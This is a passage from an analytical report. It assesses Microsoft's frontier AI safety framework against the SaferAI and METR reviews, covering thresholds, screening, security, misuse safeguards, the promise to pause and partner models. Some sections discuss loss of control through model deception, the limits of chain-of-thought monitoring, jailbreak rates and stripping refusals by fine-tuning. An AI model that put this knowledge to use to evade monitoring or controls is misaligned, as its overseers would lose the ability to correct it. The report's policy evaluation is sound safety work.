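If the product team's argument succeeds and the rating becomes medium a week before launch, someone writes the recommendation and the documents go to an officer or a delegate. Microsoft does not say who writes the recommendation. A tester who disagrees can record doubts about the evaluation or use the channels for staff concerns, but neither step delays the release, and the framework does not require the officer to answer the objection. No rule prevents the delegate from being an executive who shares responsibility for the product's sales. The officer or delegate has to judge whether the team acted in good faith, and the team meets that standard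 if it believes its own argument.

OpenAI's process would put the same argument before its advisory group, which could recommend against release, though the leadership could overrule it. At G42, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel would be members of the body overseeing the model. Neither process guarantees a better decision, but each would give the tester a way to object other than filing a complaint.

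Customers and the public would learn the model's risk classification, but Microsoft doesn't say when it would publish the rating or whether it would be the one from before or after mitigation. If Microsoft published only the rating from after mitigation, readers would see "medium" and wouldn't know that the model had been rated high until the final week.

The 2026 version repeats the passage on release decisions word for word and adds one sentence at the end. Microsoft will now report information about tracked capabilities "as required by regulation and as appropriate to effectively manage frontier risks". Microsoft does not specify who receives the report, when, or what rating triggers it. Stelling and colleagues had recommended a stronger commitment, to alert authorities when a model reaches a critical threshold. In this example, the law would determine whether Microsoft had to tell a regulator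 about the dispute before the launch.

If criminals later used the model in a serious attack, the incident process that Microsoft added in 2026 would apply, but Microsoft does not say who decides that an incident is serious or who can withdraw the model. Anthropic's version 2.2 is more specific about the possible responses, which include restricting access and pausing training.

The officers' approval has no expiry date either. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft repeats the deeper capability assessment when the released model's risk profile changes materially, for example after significant fine-tuning. Microsoft does not say that the new results go back to the officers who approved the release.

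## Which dangers are tested for, and what triggers closer testing

Microsoft gives a model a risk rating only if it does unusually well on general benchmarks. The list of dangers, the screening and the wording of the thresholds therefore determine whether the executives who approve releases ever see a high rating. Of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed, Microsoft got one of the lowest marks for choosing which dangers to look for and one of the highest for how hard and how often it tests.

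### The dangers on the list

The 2025 version tracks three capabilities related to CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft chose them because it believed they could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It left longer-term and more speculative dangers to research. Harms such as discrimination, which depend on local laws and on how customers use a model, fall under its wider Responsible AI rules.

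This list is typical. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found that the twelve policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Microsoft covers all three. Amazon's list is almost identical. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also covered at least one of four other dangers: persuasion, loss of control, models that copy themselves to other servers, and models that pretend to share their developers' goals.

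Microsoft defines autonomy more broadly than Amazon or Anthropic, which track a model's ability to do AI research and development. Microsoft includes expert-level work of any kind, so a model that could run a company's accounts for a week without supervision might rate high even if it could not do AI research.

METR also checked each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, and a timetable for evaluations. Only the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42 had all nine. But METR did not grade quality. Meta's policy, which METR listed as having no evaluation timetable, scored higher than Microsoft's in SaferAI's assessment, by 21 percent to 18.

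### What the screening looks for

Microsoft has three requirements for a benchmark in its leading indicator assessment. Even the best models must typically score below 70 percent on it. It must measure an advanced general ability, so a test of financial market prediction would not qualify. It must also contain enough questions that random variation in a model's answers does not determine the result. Microsoft does not name any of the benchmarks in its framework.

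The 70 percent rule requires Microsoft to replace benchmarks as models master them, so a released model may face different questions at its six-monthly screening than it did at launch. This keeps the screening difficult but makes results harder to compare over time.

Under the 2025 definition of "frontier capabilities", a model gets closer testing if it makes a significant jump in one of the six general abilities or leads in most of them. Microsoft does not say how large a significant jump must be. A new model that beats the best existing scores by two points on three abilities and falls slightly short on the other three would avoid closer testing unless one of those gains counted as a significant jump. If it also led narrowly on a fourth ability, it would get closer testing.

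The definition depends on how a model ranks against others, but a model can be dangerous without leading the field. For example, the best model on the market might already be able to help a moderately skilled attacker find undiscovered software flaws, while its developer blocks such requests and monitors its users. If Microsoft then trained an equally capable model, the new model would not be ahead of the frontier, so Microsoft could release it under its ordinary rules. Attackers would then have a second model to try, whose hacking skills Microsoft had not examined.

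Microsoft could reply that it judges risk by what a model adds to existing tools, and that a follower adds less than a leader. That is a good reply if the leading model is free to download, but much weaker if safeguards restrict the leader's dangerous abilities, because the follower might then be the first model to make them easily available. This matters in practice because Microsoft is still catching up. Under the 2025 definition, MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI compares with a mid-range Anthropic model, would probably not have needed closer testing.

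The other weakness is that none of the six abilities is specific to weapons or hacking. Microsoft argues that general benchmarks are currently the most useful early warning. This is plausible for a large general-purpose model, since the skills used in software engineering overlap with those used to find software flaws. It is less convincing for a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject, which could become much better at one dangerous task without any noticeable gain in general ability.

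In the 2025 version, the trigger of 10^26 operations was the only condition for screening that an outsider could check, at least when Microsoft disclosed a model's training compute. The other conditions depended on Microsoft's intentions and expectations. But the trigger counted only pre-training, and Microsoft acknowledged that newer methods improve models in other ways, including by giving them more computing power while they answer a question.

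### The thresholds for cyberattacks

Microsoft uses the same four ratings as OpenAI's first safety framework, which also allowed release only if a model was rated medium or below after mitigation. To rate a model for offensive cyberoperations, testers have to consider the attacker's skill, the seriousness of the attack and how much of the work the model does. These factors can lead to different ratings.

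A model that runs a phishing campaign by itself, picking victims, writing to them, answering their replies and collecting their passwords, falls between Microsoft's descriptions of medium and high. Medium covers help with finding targets and planning "but not execution". High requires help with "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, and most phishing is neither. The choice of rating decides whether the model needs further review and mitigation.

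The high and critical ratings overlap. If a beginner used a model to find an undiscovered flaw and shut down a hospital's computers, the attack would fit high because it is highly disruptive, and critical because a low-skilled person exploited a major vulnerability. Presumably the higher rating would apply, although Microsoft does not say so. The overlap is less serious than the gap below high, since either rating blocks release until Microsoft has reduced the risk.

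Every high and critical threshold for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks includes the phrase "meaningful uplift", meaning a real improvement in what an attacker could do without the model. Stelling and colleagues complain that most companies use such phrases without specifying what counts as meaningful. Their complaint is about the industry, but it applies to Microsoft. Microsoft also defines the tracked capability in terms of "significant" uplift without explaining whether that is more than "meaningful".

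Microsoft sets no minimum difference or level of confidence for deciding whether a model gives meaningful help. Suppose it recruits forty people with modest computing skills and gives them a week to break into a copy of a power company's network. Twenty have the new model and twenty have only existing tools. Seven people succeed with the model and three succeed without it. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but a lead at least that large would appear by chance in about one trial in seven even if the model gave no help. One tester could reasonably call the result meaningful and another could call it noise.

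Other companies are more precise about parts of this comparison. Anthropic's policy, in a passage METR quotes, compares what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding, up to a year and no specialist training at the start. Anthropic still has to decide what counts as a significant difference, but the conditions are fixed, whereas Microsoft's point of comparison changes as other tools improve. Meta describes the attack instead of the attacker. Stelling and colleagues reproduce one of its scenarios, the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that has all its security updates and requires more than a password to log in.

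Microsoft's own rule about benchmarks supports its preference for flexible descriptions over numbers, because a threshold written as a benchmark score would become outdated once the benchmark became too easy. Descriptions can also produce usable ratings. According to METR, OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, a criterion close to Microsoft's description of medium.

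Outsiders can check a company's models against its thresholds when those thresholds are published as numbers. xAI published numerical thresholds in a draft of its framework in February 2025 and removed them from the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Outsiders cannot make a similar check on Microsoft.

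### A model that can work for twelve hours

The thresholds for advanced autonomy look more precise because they refer to time, with "a few hours" of human labour for medium and "multiple days" for high. But it is unclear which rating would apply to a model that reliably completes tasks that would take a skilled person twelve hours.

Twelve hours is more than a few hours but arguably less than multiple days, since it is a day and a half of work at eight hours a day and only half a day by the clock. Microsoft does not define a day or success. A model that finishes twelve-hour tasks nine times out of ten is very different from one that finishes them half the time, though the second might still be highly reliable on three-hour tasks. Two testers with the same results could report different task lengths because they required different success rates.

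The rest of the wording may help, since a medium model still needs a person to correct complex errors. If the new model recovers from its own mistakes throughout the twelve hours, it no longer fits that description, and a cautious tester would rate it high. If people had to correct it twice, medium fits better. Microsoft also rates a model high if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level, however long they take. A model that can only write software might therefore rate high, while one with a wider range of skills might not.

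Microsoft has no rule that a model that falls between two descriptions gets the higher rating. Such a rule would be easy to add and would settle both this case and the phishing example. Without one, the team that wants to release the model can reasonably argue for medium even when the person who assigns the rating has good reason to choose high.

The step from high to critical is much larger. A critical model must "fully automate" AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost. On a strict reading, a model that did nearly all of this work while a few researchers chose the projects would still be rated high, even if it made progress several times faster. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is based on the speed of progress. A model crosses it by bringing about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress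 took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months, whether or not people are still involved.

### SaferAI's marks for the 2025 version

The table lists the marks by Stelling and colleagues that concern the choice of dangers, the thresholds and the testing.

| Criterion | Microsoft | Best mark among the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the known dangers | 25% | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 75% |
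| Justifying the dangers left out | 0% | OpenAI, 50% |
| Searching for unknown dangers | 0% | Amazon, 10% |
| Using and publishing risk models | 0% | Meta and xAI, 50% |
| Thresholds in words | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 50% |
| Thresholds in numbers | 10% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic, 25% |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | 75% | OpenAI, 90% |
| Testing frequency | 75% | Anthropic, 100% |
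| Accounting for later enhancements | 50% | Anthropic, 50% |

Microsoft scored 7 percent for risk identification, tied with Naver and Cohere for the lowest of the twelve companies. That score combines 13 percent for classifying known dangers, zero for looking for unknown ones and 5 percent for risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm.

Microsoft differed most from its competitors on risk modelling, where it was the only company to score zero for using risk models and publishing them. Its 2025 framework mentions "threat models" in passing, as a guide to how much effort testers should put in, but does not describe any. Microsoft received 50 percent for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks, because it promised to assess severity and likelihood and to include the highest-priority risks in the framework. Only Cohere scored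 higher on this.

Microsoft's zero for unknown dangers is less distinctive, since no company scored above 10 percent. A company that tests only for the dangers on its list will find new ones only by accident. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first framework had a dedicated workstream for new kinds of risk, which OpenAI later dropped.

Microsoft scored 13 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17, partly because its thresholds contain undefined phrases and partly because it never says how much harm it would accept. xAI, by comparison, names more than one hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from certain kinds of misuse. SaferAI wanted companies to combine a level of harm with a probability, but none did.

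It is hard to explain why Microsoft received 25 percent for its thresholds in words, the same as Google DeepMind. Microsoft uses four levels, and Stelling and colleagues praise companies that use several, while they describe Google DeepMind's single level as less mature. Vague wording presumably counted for more than the number of levels, but then it is odd that Anthropic received 50 percent, since its thresholds rely on words such as "significantly" and "substantially".

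Microsoft did much better on the testing itself. It scored 50 percent on the criteria for monitoring what models can do, second only to Anthropic's 64 percent. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for drawing out a model's full abilities because it lists its methods and relates its effort to the resources of real attackers. Five companies scored zero on that criterion. Microsoft lost marks for giving no figures, such as how much computing power testers use for fine-tuning. It says only that the resources "should be extrapolated" to those an attacker would have, which seems to allow testers to run a small experiment and estimate what a better-resourced attacker could achieve.

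Microsoft also scored 75 percent for testing frequency. In the 2025 version, its six-month schedule covers both the screening and the deeper capability assessment. Anthropic scored 100 percent because it also retests when the computing power behind its models grows by a set amount. Naver, which scored 90 percent, evaluates every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored 10 percent or less. METR looked for any statement about timing and found one from nine companies, including Amazon and xAI, which SaferAI scored at zero.

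Microsoft shared the top mark with Anthropic on accounting for later enhancements, because it repeats its tests to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The criterion also includes a safety margin, so that a model that improves between tests does not cross a dangerous threshold unnoticed. Microsoft uses the words "safety buffer" in a heading, but the text under it does not specify the buffer's size.

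### New dangers in the 2026 version

Microsoft added two dangers to its list in 2026, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example by deception, until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". The list still consists of capabilities that Microsoft believes could emerge in the short to medium term, so the company no longer counts loss of control among the speculative dangers it leaves to research.

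Microsoft says it is researching how to test for the two dangers before release and what level of risk to accept, but it has not set thresholds for them. For manipulation, it also cites its terms of use, which prohibit customers from using its AI services to misinform or manipulate people. The ban may deter some customers, but it does not measure what a model can do.

The addition should raise Microsoft's 25 percent score for covering known dangers, because the company now covers all four areas that SaferAI recommends. Google DeepMind, the only company that covered all four in the original assessment, received 75 percent. But the addition would probably count against Microsoft on thresholds, because SaferAI's criteria require one for every danger and two of Microsoft's five now have none. Google DeepMind has at least divided the danger of a misaligned model into two levels, although it calls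 them exploratory and has no firm rule about how much of that risk to accept.

### Looking for risks that are not on the list

The 2026 version also addresses the zero for unknown dangers. Microsoft says it looks for new risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm without working from a fixed list of harms. It also uses horizon scanning (watching for early signs of new developments), literature reviews, conversations with outside experts and incident monitoring. It then assesses how severe and how likely each new risk is.

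This deserves credit because no company in SaferAI's assessment described as much. For full marks, the criterion requires a search before the release of each frontier model, with details of the testers' time, access and expertise, and a similar search by outsiders. Microsoft describes a continuing programme of study but does not say that any particular model must go through it.

Risk modelling now has its own paragraph. For each tracked capability, Microsoft says it identifies specific scenarios, the people who might carry them out, how a model could make each scenario easier or harder, and the technical bottlenecks, which are the steps where an attacker is most likely to fail. For example, a criminal gang trying to shut down a water company has to enter the office network, move from there to the machines that control the pumps, and then cause damage. If gangs usually fail to reach the control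 machines, that step is the bottleneck. A model that cannot help with that step is of little use to the gang, so Microsoft can rule out the scenario early.

This should improve the screening because it adds some information about actual attacks, although the six general abilities remain the same. But it could also lead Microsoft to rule out a scenario wrongly. If the gang can skip the difficult step by bribing an employee, a model that fails at that step may still be useful to it.

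Microsoft does not publish its risk models, so it would still fall well short of Meta and xAI on that criterion. It says outside experts inform these risk models, which is less than the independent review SaferAI looks for. Microsoft describes using its scenarios to inform its tests, but does not say that a surprising result in red teaming leads to a new or revised scenario.

### Changes to the screening and to repeat tests

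Microsoft no longer uses 10^26 operations as a trigger. It now screens any model that falls under the rules for frontier models in laws such as those of the European Union, California and New York. It also screens models, including some built by other companies, after substantial fine-tuning. The advantage is that screening depends on a legal duty rather than on Microsoft's opinion of its own model. However, the 2026 version drops the 2025 commitment to cover models outside the scope of any law if Microsoft expected them to have frontier capabilities.

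One clear improvement is that Microsoft now screens a model after post-training, the stage in which developers refine a finished base model, as well as during and after pre-training and before release. Much of a model's skill at reasoning and using tools comes from post-training, so an earlier test could easily miss it.

The framework no longer defines "frontier capabilities", though showing them is still the most important condition in the process and is required for a model to qualify for the deeper capability assessment. Microsoft could be using a stricter test than before, perhaps one that includes models that only match the leaders, or a looser one. The change log lists a new definition of substantial fine-tuning but does not mention this deletion, unless it is one of the "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

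In the 2025 version, test results and outside risk factors "then inform" the decision on a model's rating, but in the 2026 version they "may also inform" it. Microsoft still says elsewhere that it uses the results to assign the rating, so the practice may not have changed. Stelling and colleagues mark down this kind of discretionary language because readers cannot tell what the company has promised.

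Repeat testing has more clearly weakened. Microsoft still screens models every six months, but it now repeats the deeper capability assessment only after a material change in a released model's risk profile. Both of its examples of such a change involve fine-tuning.

Suppose Microsoft releases a model in March with a medium rating for cyberattacks, and in August researchers publish a way to make dozens of copies work together as a hacking team. The model is now more dangerous, although nobody has altered it. Under the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft would have had to test the model's hacking skills again by September, and its testers were supposed to try arrangements of this kind. Under the 2026 version, Microsoft repeats the general benchmarks, but newer models have probably overtaken this one by then, so the screening is unlikely to lead to closer testing. That would probably happen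 only if someone at Microsoft decided that the August discovery was a material change.

There is a reasonable case for the new rule. Expert testing is expensive, and repeating it on an unchanged model usually gives the same result. Requiring a test when something changes can also bring testing forward, because Microsoft would not have to wait out the six months. Microsoft says it wanted to follow "emerging industry standards", but does not name them. SaferAI's marks suggest that the industry was a poor model to follow, since most companies had almost no fixed schedule.

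SaferAI would very likely count the change as a weakening. Stelling and colleagues list Google DeepMind's move from a set timetable to "regular" evaluations among the changes that lowered its scores. They also object when companies weaken commitments without giving a reason. Microsoft does better on this point, because its change log at least discloses the new schedule and briefly explains the change.

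The effect on Microsoft's overall score would be small, however. Testing frequency is worth 1.25 of SaferAI's 100 points, so losing every mark for it would lower Microsoft's score by less than one point. Raising its mark for covering known dangers from 25 to 75 percent would add 2.5 points. Microsoft could therefore gain more points by naming two dangers it cannot yet test for than it would lose by ending scheduled tests for the three it can test for.

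## Safeguards, security and the promise to pause

A high or critical rating obliges Microsoft to protect the model better, limit what people can do with it and, if those measures fail, stop. Microsoft's best result from SaferAI was in this area. Stelling and colleagues gave it 28 percent for what they call risk treatment, against a median of 21. Only Anthropic (41) and OpenAI (38) scored higher.

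### Where the 28 percent comes from

The score averages two parts. Microsoft scored 27 percent on the first, which covers the safeguards themselves, and ranked fifth behind Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It ranked third on the second, with 29 percent. That part covers monitoring, including how well a company tests its models, whether it checks that safeguards keep working, and whether it publishes the results.

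About ten of the 28 points come from Microsoft's methods for testing dangerous capabilities, which are not safeguards. Security adds about nine, misuse safeguards four and the promise to publish results three. Amazon scored highest of the twelve companies on safeguards, at 38 percent, but finished with 23 because it scored only 8 on monitoring.

| Criterion | Microsoft | Best mark among the other eleven |
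|---|---|---|
| Security measures | 49% | Amazon, 74% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 40% |
| Safeguards against loss of control | 5% | OpenAI, 30% |
| Checking that safeguards keep working | 4% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% |
| Promise to pause | 25% | Meta, 75% |

The promise to pause counts towards a different part of SaferAI's assessment, risk analysis and evaluation.

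### Protecting the weights

In both versions, every model that goes through the leading indicator assessment gets baseline security. Microsoft then adds protection based on the model's rating before mitigation. This is the right rating to use, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

For models rated high, Microsoft gives examples of how it would stop most criminals and insiders from stealing the weights. These include encrypting the weights, allowing only core researchers and the safety and security teams to access those of its most capable models, and layering defences so that one can fail without exposing the weights. Testers also try to steal the weights by imitating likely attackers, and they come from outside the company "where appropriate".

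Microsoft's 49 percent combines two marks from Stelling and colleagues: 75 percent for defining its measures precisely and 10 percent for proof that they are sufficient. Their detailed scores weight the first mark at 60 percent and the second at 40. The same weights give Amazon 74 percent from marks of 90 and 50. Their overview table lists a weight of 35 percent for the first mark, which appears to be an error because it reproduces neither total.

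Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security and specifies its encryption standards. Amazon also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as its designers specified, on its most sensitive components. Microsoft gives only examples of security measures, and Stelling and colleagues want it to commit to particular ones and argue in advance that they will hold. A failed attempt at simulated theft shows that one team could not get in with the time and tools it had, but in their view such evidence does not amount to that argument.

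Microsoft's 10 percent looks low, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received 25 percent for testing their security, which Microsoft also promises to do. Its 75 percent looks high, because OpenAI received 50 percent for a framework that also details security for models with high capability but not for those with critical capability. If SaferAI had given Microsoft the same two marks as OpenAI, Microsoft's security score would be 40 percent. Its total for risk treatment would then fall to just under 27, about half a point behind Google DeepMind, and it would lose third place.

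Microsoft has yet to work out much of the security it would require for a critical rating, and it describes the measures it does mention only as "likely" requirements. The 2026 version, published a year later, repeats this passage unchanged.

This gap is more serious because Microsoft increases security after it rates a model, when the weights already exist. A model that turns out to be critical could spend weeks under baseline protection while testers assess it. Screening during pre-training reduces this risk, since Microsoft can pause and add protection if a model improves unexpectedly, but general benchmarks could miss such an improvement.

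In 2026 Microsoft adopted RAND's security levels as a benchmark. The levels grade security by the strength of the attacker it can hold off, an approach similar to Microsoft's own wording for the high rating. The change is modest because the 2025 version of the framework already listed RAND's report on securing model weights among the practices Microsoft would draw on.

Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels more definitely than Microsoft does, assigning them to its capability thresholds and explaining why each is necessary. For this, Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for describing its security targets in words and 50 percent for stating them in measurable terms. Microsoft received 50 percent and zero on the same measures. The 2026 version of Microsoft's framework would probably score little better, because Microsoft does not say which level a high or critical rating requires. If it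 did, an outside security firm could test whether Microsoft had reached that level.

### Limiting misuse

Microsoft's list of misuse safeguards is reasonable (refusal training, customer guidance, abuse monitoring and staged release). Stelling and colleagues gave it 25 percent because Microsoft does not connect the safeguards to particular ratings or dangers. The threshold tables have the same entry for every high and critical rating: "Further review and mitigations required."

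Refusals can stop a chemistry graduate from getting instructions for a nerve agent, but they are of little use with a model that can automate AI research, because most people asking it to do that research, including Microsoft's own staff, would have a legitimate reason. A critical rating for advanced autonomy would probably call for limits on how Microsoft itself uses the model, and the list of safeguards contains none.

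OpenAI, by contrast, states that its misuse safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, detect harmful use, and restrict some abilities to vetted users. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75 percent for these targets and Microsoft 10 percent.

Microsoft sets a different kind of target, requiring a model to rate low or medium when testers reassess it after mitigation. This is sensible in a young field because engineers can replace refusal techniques as better ones appear. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 25 percent for using this test as evidence that its safeguards work, and no company scored higher.

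Microsoft does not say whether testers may fine-tune the model in the second assessment, as they may in the first to bring out everything it can do. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold an ability without removing it, so testers who fine-tuned the model could strip out the refusals and would probably reach the original rating again. If testers may only type requests, the second rating shows how well the refusals hold against people using the product, and it means much less for customers who can fine-tune the model.

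None of the twelve companies sets a numerical standard for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, that jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's refusals) should succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Even at a 1 percent success rate, an attacker making independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding within 70 tries. Refusals therefore depend on abuse monitoring that detects the first few dozen failures and blocks the account.

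Microsoft scored 4 percent for checking that its safeguards keep working, which is more worrying than its 25 percent for the safeguards themselves, because a refusal method that passes every test in March may fail in June after someone publishes a new jailbreak. Microsoft says only that it is "progressing work" to study models in use and assess how effective its mitigations are in the real world, and it used the same words in both versions of the framework.

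In its customer guidance, Microsoft says the documentation could list tasks that are essential for a high or critical rating and that the model reliably fails. A customer who saw the model complete one of those tasks would have good grounds to challenge the rating. Microsoft offers the list as an example and does not promise to provide one.

The clearest improvement in the 2026 version is the fuller incident process. In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised only to apply mitigations "as appropriate" and to adjust customer documentation. SaferAI would presumably now raise its score of zero for escalation procedures, although the new text has no deadlines or regular drills and doesn't mention withdrawing a released model.

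### Safeguards against loss of control

Stelling and colleagues use "assurance processes" to mean evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it is capable of it. This is the industry's weakest area of risk treatment, with a median score of 6 percent and a highest score of 30 percent, which went to OpenAI.

Microsoft's score of 5 percent is generous. The company received some credit for acknowledging that its mitigations need more research and some for having evaluators record doubts about their methods, but neither has much to do with a model that resists its developers. The 2026 version of the framework tracks loss of control but names no safeguard against it.

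The revision also removed automated monitoring of models' chain of thought, the one technique that might have counted as a safeguard. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. In the 2025 version, Microsoft said it also used this monitoring "as appropriate". Such a monitor might catch a model planning to deceive a user or switch off a safeguard, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Stelling and colleagues think developers should state and test that assumption.

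Stelling and colleagues took the deleted sentence to be about abuse by customers and gave Microsoft no credit for it, so its removal should not affect Microsoft's score. The timing is still unfortunate, because Microsoft's new definition of loss of control includes "deceptive" mechanisms. The change log does not mention the deletion. Microsoft may well still monitor written reasoning, but its framework no longer gives outsiders a reason to expect it.

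### How firm the promise to pause is

Microsoft promises that if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices catch up. The word "will" makes this firmer than xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The promise also covers development, so Microsoft could not comply by keeping a dangerous model off the market while continuing to train it.

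Stelling and colleagues agree that Microsoft's commitment to pause is clear, but they score it 25 percent and call the trigger for a pause "vague". For full marks, a company must pause whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the standard for a given level of capability. It must also have a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable and another for withdrawing a released model. Microsoft has not defined such a standard and describes neither process.

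Suppose Microsoft rates a model critical for offensive cyberoperations during development. Refusal training works well, and Microsoft rates the model medium in the second assessment. The weights still contain the original ability, and Microsoft acknowledges that security practices for critical models are not yet mature. On a strict reading, theft of the weights is a risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate, so it must stop. On a looser reading, the medium rating is enough, and the model can go to the executives for approval. The framework supports either reading, and Microsoft does not say who would choose between them.

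It is also unclear whether a pause in "development" would stop further training of the model in question or the training of any more capable successor. Anthropic's version 2.2, which received 50 percent, explicitly covered the training of more capable models.

A pause might also end without any improvement in safeguards, because Microsoft discounts dangers that existing tools already pose. If another company released an equally dangerous model for anyone to download, Microsoft's model would add less risk and its rating might drop to medium. Stelling and colleagues criticise this approach because it makes Microsoft's standard depend on how much risk other companies accept.

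Even so, Microsoft's 25 percent seems harsh beside some of the other marks. xAI received 50 percent for a promise that Stelling and colleagues describe as heavily hedged, although their method is supposed to mark down discretionary language. Their marks are also inconsistent. OpenAI has 50 percent in the main text but 25 percent, the same as Microsoft, in the overview table, while Meta has 50 percent in the text and 75 percent in the table. The criterion is worth 3.25 of SaferAI's 100 points, so raising Microsoft's mark to 50 percent would add less than one point to its overall score.

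Microsoft's promise to pause has become more unusual since SaferAI assessed it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from its policy and explained why at length. In the same month, Microsoft repeated its own promise word for word. That is a point in Microsoft's favour, although the promise is easier to keep because Microsoft doesn't define what would trigger a pause.

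The wording may also matter in court. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator who believed Microsoft should have paused would have to prove that the company had identified a risk and could not sufficiently mitigate it, and Microsoft could answer that it was still working on the mitigation.

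## Reliance on evaluations by partners

Microsoft promises to test the models it trains, guard their weights and pause if it cannot make a model safe. But someone who uses Copilot or builds on Foundry may be using a model from OpenAI or another developer. The framework sets no specific requirement for those models unless Microsoft retrains them heavily, so the only risk rating a customer can expect is the developer's own.

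### Whose models the framework covers

The 2025 version covers "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", which could mean the models Microsoft trains or the models it offers. In its April 2025 report to the G7 process, Microsoft placed the framework in the context of "the development and deployment of highly capable AI models". This supports the wider meaning, since Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models. But the entry conditions support the narrower one, because only a developer optimises a model for frontier capabilities or decides how much computing power to spend on pre-training.

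The 2026 version keeps the old phrase in its main text. Its clearest statement of scope appears only in the appendix, in two short notes on loss of control and harmful manipulation, where Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". Those two dangers have no thresholds yet, but the quoted words describe the whole framework.

The main text is also ambiguous about which models Microsoft screens. Microsoft now screens "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", which probably means models for which Microsoft itself has legal duties as the developer. Read literally, the phrase would also include OpenAI's flagship models, because they fall under laws such as California's no matter who sells them. But then Microsoft would not need its separate rule that brings other companies' frontier models into scope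 after substantial fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether this narrowed the framework. Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that the February changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy" and mainly tell the public more about existing practice. If so, OpenAI's unmodified models were already outside the framework in 2025. But the framework's change log lists a new scope and a new schedule for deeper testing, which look like changes of policy. Perhaps Microsoft's practice had changed before the text did. Neither version gives outsiders a way to find out whether Microsoft has ever rated an OpenAI model on its own scale from low to critical.

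The framework's security promises begin with the leading indicator assessment, so they do not cover a partner's model that Microsoft never screens, even if its weights are on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's general cloud security presumably protects those weights, and a contract with the developer may require more protection.

### The fine-tuning rule

The 2026 version makes an exception for models that Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes", whether they are its own or another developer's. Fine-tuning is substantial if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. Developers often keep that amount secret. When Microsoft does not know it for a third-party model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

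| Computing power used to train the base model | Microsoft screens the model if fine-tuning takes more than |
|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 operations (the rough estimate for MAI-Thinking-1) | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 operations | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Unknown, for a third-party model | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the largest models, the rule is stricter when the developer does not disclose how many operations it used. If a developer discloses that it used 10^26 operations, Microsoft can do ten times as much fine-tuning without screening the result as it could if the figure were unknown. The framework does not define when the figure counts as unknown. If OpenAI gave Microsoft the figure in confidence, or an outside researcher published a good estimate, Microsoft would have to decide whether the default still applied.

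Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less computing power than these amounts. Suppose Microsoft builds a security product by fine-tuning a partner's model with 35 billion active parameters, the same number as MAI-Thinking-1, on ten billion tokens of reports about software flaws. At six operations per active parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly one sixteen-hundredth of the default threshold. Even a model ten times larger would take less than a hundredth of the threshold. To reach the threshold with the smaller model, Microsoft would have to train it on about 16 trillion tokens, nearly half as many as it used to train the MAI base model from scratch. Reinforcement learning can use much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning because the model writes out many attempts at each problem, so an ambitious reinforcement learning programme might reach the threshold.

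The rule therefore identifies cases where Microsoft has done so much work on a model that it is close to being its developer. This is a sensible way to assign legal responsibility, and Microsoft says it revised the scope to match regulation. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or improve one harmful skill.

Microsoft does not say whether its fine-tuning rule adds up successive rounds, so two rounds that each took a fifth of the base model's computing power might both fall outside it. The rule also covers only fine-tuning by Microsoft, not by customers. For its own models, Microsoft partly addresses customer fine-tuning by treating "the ability to fine-tune the model" as a reason to repeat the deeper capability assessment. This does not help with a partner's model that has never had that assessment.

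Crossing the threshold only triggers screening on general benchmarks. A partner's leading model would probably do well on those even before Microsoft modified it, and would then go on to the deeper capability assessment. Microsoft could rate dangerous abilities that came almost entirely from the base model, after selling that model without rating it.

### What Microsoft does check

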